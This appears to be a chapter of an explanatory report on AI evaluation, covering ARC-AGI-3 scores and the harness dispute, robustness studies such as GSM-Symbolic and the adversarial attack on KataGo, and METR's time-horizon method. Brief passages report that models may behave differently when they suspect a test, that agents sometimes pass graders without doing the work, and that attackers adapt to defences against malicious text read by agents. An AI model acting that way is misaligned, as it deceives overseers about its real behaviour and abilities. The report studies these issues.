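ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press any of up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. It gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to experiment to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

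To keep the games different from one another, the designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the opening levels, which serve as tutorials. Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private, for the offline contest. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

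The score rewards efficient learning. For each level, let h be the number of actions in a good human playthrough and a the number the agent used:

level score = (h / a)²

The score for each level is capped slightly above 1, so an exceptional result on one level can't make up for several failures. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level. One that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent, but the tester stops an agent at five times the human figure. Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent's score for a game can't exceed the total weight of the levels it finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

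An agent could therefore score 25 per cent by winning every game with twice as many actions as the baseline, or by winning a quarter of the games at human efficiency and making no progress in the rest. The score doesn't distinguish between these results, though the difference matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent.

The human comparison needs similar care, because ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players solved one public game, but only six of twelve solved another. The baseline h comes from the better half of the players who completed a level. OpenAI later estimated from the published human games that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public set.

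The score also excludes training and any computation between actions, because the foundation chose to count only actions that change the game. This suits settings where each action is risky or expensive, but a model can match human efficiency by this measure after practising on far more games than any person has played.

### Six months of scores

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.51 per cent on the semi-private games. In a five-level game, finishing only the tutorial level at human efficiency earns 6.7 per cent, so the launch models barely got past the tutorials. The best verified score was still only 1.5 per cent on 30 June, according to *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026). *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the record in July at 7.8 per cent.

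Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a second one, the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, the model carries only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. The model used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. It described the games in compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

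Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the figures that the foundation released with its prize results in December.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
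| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Progress in the contest for offline systems was just as fast. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed the 85 per cent target. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's puzzles were hidden. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. No single technique seems to explain such results. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that reached 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open Chinese model on one graphics card. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. Frieder credits the score to the combination of many such choices.

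### The dispute over the harness

At launch, the foundation barred developers from using their own harnesses on its official leaderboard, and it had good evidence for this policy. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness while working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The harness seemed to contain its builders' insights about certain games, which did not help the model on others. Zeng and colleagues later reached 99 per cent on the public games with a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program. They reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result, which raises the total.

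OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness lowered the model's scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 40 frames.

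OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products, one to keep the model's reasoning and one to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games roughly tripled, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Some coverage compared the 38.3 per cent with the model's official score of 7.8 per cent, but the official score came from the harder semi-private games.

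Chollet accepted much of this. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. Different companies' settings would create "a potential parity issue", which he considered acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

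GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show what the standard harness adds to the task:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With its earlier reasoning available, the model did almost perfectly at all four levels. Without it, more thinking per move helped a great deal, presumably because the model had to keep rebuilding its understanding of the game. The standard score therefore reflects both how well a model learns games and how well it can write notes to itself and recover its understanding from them. Some work requires that second skill, but the benchmark's name doesn't indicate that the score depends on it.

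A low score may therefore reflect the set-up more than the model. Earlier in 2026, the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation traced the models' scores, which were below 1 per cent, to faults in reasoning. OpenAI later examined similar runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed much of the confusion to the harness. The harness may also have caused some of the errors in the earlier study, but nobody can tell how many without rerunning those models.

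A high score may depend just as much on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra at high effort scores 99.9 per cent with the adapter and 54.8 per cent without it. A company that builds its own agent and discards the reasoning between steps should expect a score closer to the lower figure. The ranking of models can also depend on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent with the adapter, so no model can beat it there.

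The harness explains only part of the rise in scores. With the standard harness, scores rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent between March and September as the models changed. With OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, far below GPT-6 Astra's score on the semi-private games about five weeks later.

### From a test of novelty to general competence

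ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is not claiming the model is AGI. Someone could argue for the stronger conclusion that a near-perfect score shows general competence, because a model can win these unfamiliar games only by learning them on the spot, and that ability should help it in other unfamiliar work.

The public examples give reason to doubt the claim that the games are new. A developer can study the 25 public games, generate thousands more with the same grid and keys, and train on them. The *ARC-AGI-3* report, written with the experience of ARC-AGI-2 in mind, calls this domain-specific overfitting. The foundation can refuse to list a harness made for the benchmark, but it can't inspect what went into a commercial model's training.

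One reply is that the private games have mostly different mechanics. A model trained on the format would know to test each key and look for a goal, but it would still have to discover rules it had never seen. This reply has some force, but it would be stronger if anyone could measure how much practice helps. That would require a fresh set of games matched in difficulty to the old ones, like the set of problems Hugh Zhang and colleagues built for arithmetic. Comparing public with private scores isn't enough, because the private games are harder for people too. Outsiders can do little of this work because ARC Prize publishes only total scores for the private games, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page.

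Systems in the offline contest have no internet connection, so the fully private games can't leak to a developer, and the best system still scored 72.56 per cent. But contestants are allowed to design their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The official leaderboard excludes harnesses of that kind, but it sends its games to the developers' servers, where they could leak.

The inference from games to other work is weaker still. Every game is deterministic, has a fixed goal and takes place on a small grid, and ARC Prize concedes that this is nothing like the complexity of the real world. The agent can also try things without doing much harm if they fail, which a surgeon or a payroll office can't. Results on the older puzzles show that a system can do fairly well in such a domain without wider abilities, such as being able to write a letter. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an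 hour and a half, and it scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Case and Danger scored 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles using a program with no neural network and 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*).

Defenders of the series reply that these narrow systems score far below the leading ones, and that a test must be narrow in content to exclude knowledge. They also point out that ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and that the same kind of model went on to make coding agents commercially useful. This is a reasonable argument that the tests detect something that matters elsewhere, but it rests on one episode, and models improved on most other benchmarks in the same period.

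The most direct evidence against the inference is that the same models fail some easy tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Fable 5.2, which led with the standard harness, both failed some of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. A model that learns a strange game efficiently can evidently still misread a picture. Even within the games, the evidence for dependability is modest. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent covers the 55 semi-private games, the rule of three puts its failure rate on further games of the same kind below about 5 per cent. That estimate applies only when the model uses the adapter.

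Tests of new kinds of task also become outdated sooner than they used to. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test invention, in early 2027. The best evidence of how models handle a new kind of task comes from the first weeks after a test's release, before developers have had time to train for its format. Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1 per cent, but the harness had probably discarded the reasoning of at least OpenAI's models. Rerunning the March models on the private games with the models' reasoning preserved would show how much of the failure was due to the models rather than the harness.

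## Robustness to changed wording, changed conditions and hostile opponents

A system can pass a held-out test and still fail when someone rewords a question, uses the system in a new setting or deliberately looks for its weak points. The same system can look excellent or useless depending on whether a tester measures its performance on average, on a different mix of cases or on the worst possible input.

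### Average, shifted and worst-case performance

Let c(x) be 1 if the system handles input x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let S(x) be the set of allowed versions of x, such as every rewording that keeps its meaning. Let D be the distribution that the test cases come from, and D′ the distribution that the system meets in use. In order of severity, the measures are:

- average performance under harmless changes, E[ c(x′) ], with x drawn from D and x′ drawn at random from S(x);
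- performance under distribution shift, E[ c(x) ], with x drawn from D′;
- worst-case performance, E[ min c(x′) over all x′ in S(x) ], with x drawn from D.

The worst-case measure gives credit for a question only if the system gets every allowed version of it right.

Suppose there are 100 ways to word each question, and a system fails on exactly one wording of each. If users pick wordings at random, it scores 99 per cent. If it is deployed in a region where half the users use the bad wording, it scores 50 per cent. Its worst-case score is 0, because an opponent who knows the bad wordings can make it fail on every question. A second system that fails on all 100 wordings of one question in a hundred scores 99 per cent both on average and in the worst case.

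A test with one wording per question can't distinguish these two systems. Even ten wordings of each question would expose a failure on only 10 per cent of the first system's questions. Testers who care about the worst case therefore search for failures with methods that learn from each attempt. Any failures they find put an upper limit on the system's worst-case performance, though finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

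### Shortcut learning

Performance often falls under a distribution shift because the system has learned a rule that works only in its training conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut. It works well on new cases from the training distribution but fails on cases that differ from them systematically.

In their simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could classify every training picture correctly by shape, position or the number of white pixels, and nothing in the data favoured shape (a problem called underspecification). It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position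 no longer indicated which shape was shown, it did no better than guessing, so it must have learned position.

The same thing happened with a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It worked well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from others. The program had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. If 30 per cent of one hospital's scans show pneumonia and only 1 per cent of another's do, recognising the hospital helps to predict the diagnosis. A held-out test with scans from the same hospitals would not reveal this.

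Geirhos and colleagues doubted that larger datasets would remove shortcuts, because most photographs of cows show them on grass, however many a developer collects. A tester can expose a shortcut by removing the cue, for example with a picture of a cow on a beach, but must first suspect that the model relies on that cue.

Recent models often write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested, so a test can itself be a changed condition. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that such a model may behave better than it would in use, or worse because its actions seem to have no real consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which voiced suspicion had little effect on behaviour. But it also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. These doubts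 have made behaviour in tests a weaker guide to behaviour in use.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Apple, tested whether language models could still solve school mathematics questions after small changes to them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. They also made versions with extra conditions, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

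In one arithmetic problem with an irrelevant detail added, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
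|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Extra conditions make a question harder, so the lower scores in that column do not by themselves show a lack of robustness. Adding irrelevant statements is a fairer test, and it lowered the scores of all 25 models. For some models, the drop persisted even when the prompt contained eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

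The evidence from changed numbers is weak. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) point out that a score of 88 per cent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way. When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions of the questions, and one did significantly better. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers. One original question had a total of 62 toys, but its template drew totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by about 4.5 points through addition errors alone. The model's overall drop was 5.9 points.

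Mirzadeh and colleagues reply in an appendix that most of the drops are significant under their own test, which treats each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. They concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Those assumptions are more reasonable here, because a score on 100 questions is only an estimate.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for 50 versions of one question not being independent of each other. Eight models showed a significant effect, and larger numbers in the questions explained about half of these cases. The other failures had different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write a program to do the arithmetic, and gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples listed the quantities first.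 Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

None of this removes the effect of irrelevant statements, which was also significant for every model in the 2025 reanalysis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether such statements are irrelevant. Apple had not released its questions with these statements, so the study had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new distracting statement for each of about 1,000 problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all did worse on the full set, and GPT-4o's drop was almost the same as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the statements and judged only 117 of 945 to be irrelevant. On those 117, no model lost more than two points.

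A statement such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" might well make a careful reader wonder which price to use. Many of the 2024 errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of confusing questions. But ambiguity can't explain all of them. In one original question the prices were explicitly current, and o1-preview still reduced them by 10 per cent because the question mentioned that they had been lower a year earlier. Using a language model to decide which statements are irrelevant is also somewhat circular, because it may keep the ones that language models easily ignore. A second model doing the same check kept about three times as many statements, but the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero.

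Other tests from 2026 show that robustness now varies greatly from model to model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 questions and found that irrelevant context caused a collapse only in the older GPT-4o-mini, while stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME competition problems, which are harder. Average accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about as much for two smaller open models. All the models handled substituted words fairly well, and most of the damage came from changes to the structure of the text.

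Claude Opus 4.6 could ignore irrelevant statements in school problems and still lose half its accuracy when the layout of a harder problem changed. Robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another. The Princeton study found that agents also remain sensitive to paraphrasing of their instructions.

### The adversary that beat KataGo

These tests all measure average performance over changes that the testers chose in advance. The clearest evidence about the worst case comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and compete to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

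KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines per move, called visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. The adversary played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. At first it would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it started against early versions and moved on to stronger ones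 as it improved.

The first adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, through a technicality: it got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary against the patched program with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

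This second adversary found a much deeper weakness. It places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, most simply by capturing the small group inside it, but it doesn't take them. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until just before the adversary captures the ring, often until the last move.

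The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily.

People could copy the method because it is a general plan, not a long sequence of exact moves. A human player only has to build the right shape and keep KataGo from interrupting, which is easy when KataGo doesn't react to the threat. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. According to the project's website, *Adversarial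 policies in Go*, the plan is simple enough for an amateur. Other players have since used it against several other leading Go programs.

### Three defences and how they failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

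In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer, and also tested two new defences. In the first new defence, an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

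| Defence | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | new ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
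| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | ring with dense surroundings | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Every defence failed, though not equally. The new attack on the nine-round program won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder to find and less dependable. It also weakened the program, which lost 66 per cent of its games to the undefended KataGo of 2022. The last row overstates the vision transformer's weakness, because its adversary had far more training in total than the transformer did. However, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, even though it had never trained against it and loses to amateurs.

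The defended programs learned to stop the attacks they had met but not close variants. To people, the variants differ only slightly, and the same defence works against all of them. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. The transformer's failure counts against this explanation, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the more likely cause. If a program plays only opponents like itself, a ring's safety may decide few of its games, so a faulty rule would rarely make it lose.

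The online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* considers whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could remove, or so many that a new adversary will always find another. The results support something in between. Most of the new attacks used rings again, which suggests one persistent fault, but the gift attack was quite different. Tseng and colleagues report that a later network combining convolution with a transformer, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

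The same thing has happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network against an attacker cut successful attacks on its main weak point by 96 per cent and lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point.

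### Whether the result carries over to language models

The Go results show that a system can perform very well on average and still have a weakness that leads it to make mistakes a beginner would avoid. Ordinary use was also a poor way to find this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw.

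Tseng and colleagues argue that other systems are likely to be harder to protect than Go programs. Go allows a limited set of legal moves per turn, its programs play far better than people, and because the game is a contest, training should already reward resistance to hostile play. A language model accepts almost any text, so an attacker has far more to try.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. Language models learn from text by many different people, so they are less likely than KataGo to have encountered only one style of opponent. Wang and colleagues could also play against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, whereas a company can watch for suspicious requests to its model and change the model between attempts. The particular flaw in KataGo is therefore weak evidence about language models.

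The attacker's advantage of moving last does seem to carry over from Go to AI agents. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attackers can adapt to defences that look for malicious text in what an agent reads. The defences that held up best in its tests set stricter limits on where the agent's instructions to its tools may come from. Resistance to all known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because KataGo's defenders could claim it each time before a new attack succeeded.

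### Whether worst-case standards are fair

One objection is that no person would pass a worst-case test either. People misjudge optical illusions, and animals take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart but were smelling the paint. People are also harder to test than programs, because nobody can play a million games against a frozen copy of a person. They may have blind spots as bad as KataGo's that no one has had the means to find.

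Tseng and colleagues propose a standard they call human robustness. It involves an observer who knows everything about a game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The standard doesn't count an illusion against a system if it also fools people. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring of stones almost every time. A program with fixed weights also can't learn from a defeat as people do, so it will lose to the same trick again.

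Some uses do not require even a fair worst-case standard. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. Someone who sends it 20 ordinary requests a day would wait about 137 years, on average, for a failure. An attacker who automates a million random attempts has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one input that causes a failure, and may then be able to use that input against every copy of the system.

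Worst-case performance matters most when someone gains from a failure, as with fraud detection, spam filters and agents that read messages from strangers. It also matters when a single failure could be disastrous, as in a self-driving car, even if nobody is trying to cause one. It matters much less for a program that drafts letters for someone who will read them before sending. Few people have a reason to trick a program that reads X-rays, so the most useful test for it uses scans from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

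## Long tasks and accumulating errors

An agent that moves a company's records to a new database may take hundreds of actions, and one bad action can ruin the result. A system that handles each step well when tested on it separately can still fail the whole task. The best-known measure of competence on long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

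### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a second or two and the hardest about 30 hours. One task is to identify which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). Others are to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (9 minutes), to convert data by working out the rules from examples (56 minutes), and to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 (8 hours). All the tasks have automatic graders.

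METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the length is 2 hours. If nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates:

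success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and T50 and β are fitted separately for each agent. T50 is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals T50. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is fitted against the logarithm of human time, so going from 1 to 2 minutes counts as much as going from 1 to 2 hours. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

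T80 = T50 · (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours if β is 1, but only about 38 minutes if β is 0.5.

A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 10 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't count work that splits into independent pieces as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. The people METR timed were new to the projects, so a 2-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer 2 hours, and an experienced member of the team might need much less.

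### The figures for November 2026

In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

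Kwa and colleagues had projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon instead doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, models would reach it around September 2027. But it is unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. In a later note on the method's limitations, METR's Thomas Kwa points out that people usually do months-long work with others, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

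Estimates of any one model's horizon are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. The intervals are wide mainly because the older suite has only about 230 tasks, few of them long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

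The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged the older suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks over eight hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the newer suite are also estimates. Agents sometimes pass the automatic grader without doing the work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours.

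The trend is more reliable than the individual figures because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. Only a very large error could hide growth from 110 minutes to 27 hours in about a year and a half.

### The constant-hazard model

Few employers would give a model work that it fails half the time, so they would rather know its 80% or 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, the same number that the rule of three requires for a failure rate below 1%. Nearly all of these tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

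Without such data, the only way to get a 99% horizon is to assume something about how success falls with length. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest assumption, a constant hazard rate, in which every stretch of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If an agent gets through one hour's worth of a task with probability q, it gets through t hours' worth with probability q^t. Since q^T50 is one half by definition,

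success probability = 0.5^(t / T50)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. Success falls to s at a task length of T50 · log₂(1/s), which is 0.32 T50 for 80 per cent success and 0.0145 T50 for 99 per cent. A model with a 27-hour horizon would fail in about 2.5 per cent of the human-hours it worked through. Its 80% horizon would be 8.7 hours and its 99% horizon 23 minutes, though these figures are calculated from the formula and have not been measured. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate shortens the horizon about tenfold, so the 99.9% horizon would be just over 2 minutes.

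In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter. Ord has since concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably isn't constant. Agents do worse than the constant-hazard formula predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

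This correction came from Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

success probability = 0.5^((t / T50)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls with length if κ is less than 1. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online model of what agents cost to use, puts Hamilton's estimates at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The choice of curve makes a large difference to the 99% horizon, even when every curve starts from the same 50% horizon of 27 hours:

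| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes |
| Logistic, with an 80% horizon one fifth of T50 | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

### Mixed difficulty and recovery from mistakes

The hazard, or failure rate per step, can fall during a task even if agents don't become more reliable as they work, simply because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at 1 per cent of steps on easy tasks and 20 per cent on hard ones, and starts equal numbers of each. At first it fails at 10.5 per cent of steps overall. After ten steps it has failed most of the hard tasks, so about nine in ten of the surviving runs are on easy ones. The overall failure rate is now 3 per cent per step, although the rate for each kind of task hasn't changed.

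METR's results show this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but 50% is a poor estimate of its chance of success on most tasks of about that length. A user who can tell these three groups of tasks apart, or who runs each task several times as pass^k requires, can do better than the horizon suggests.

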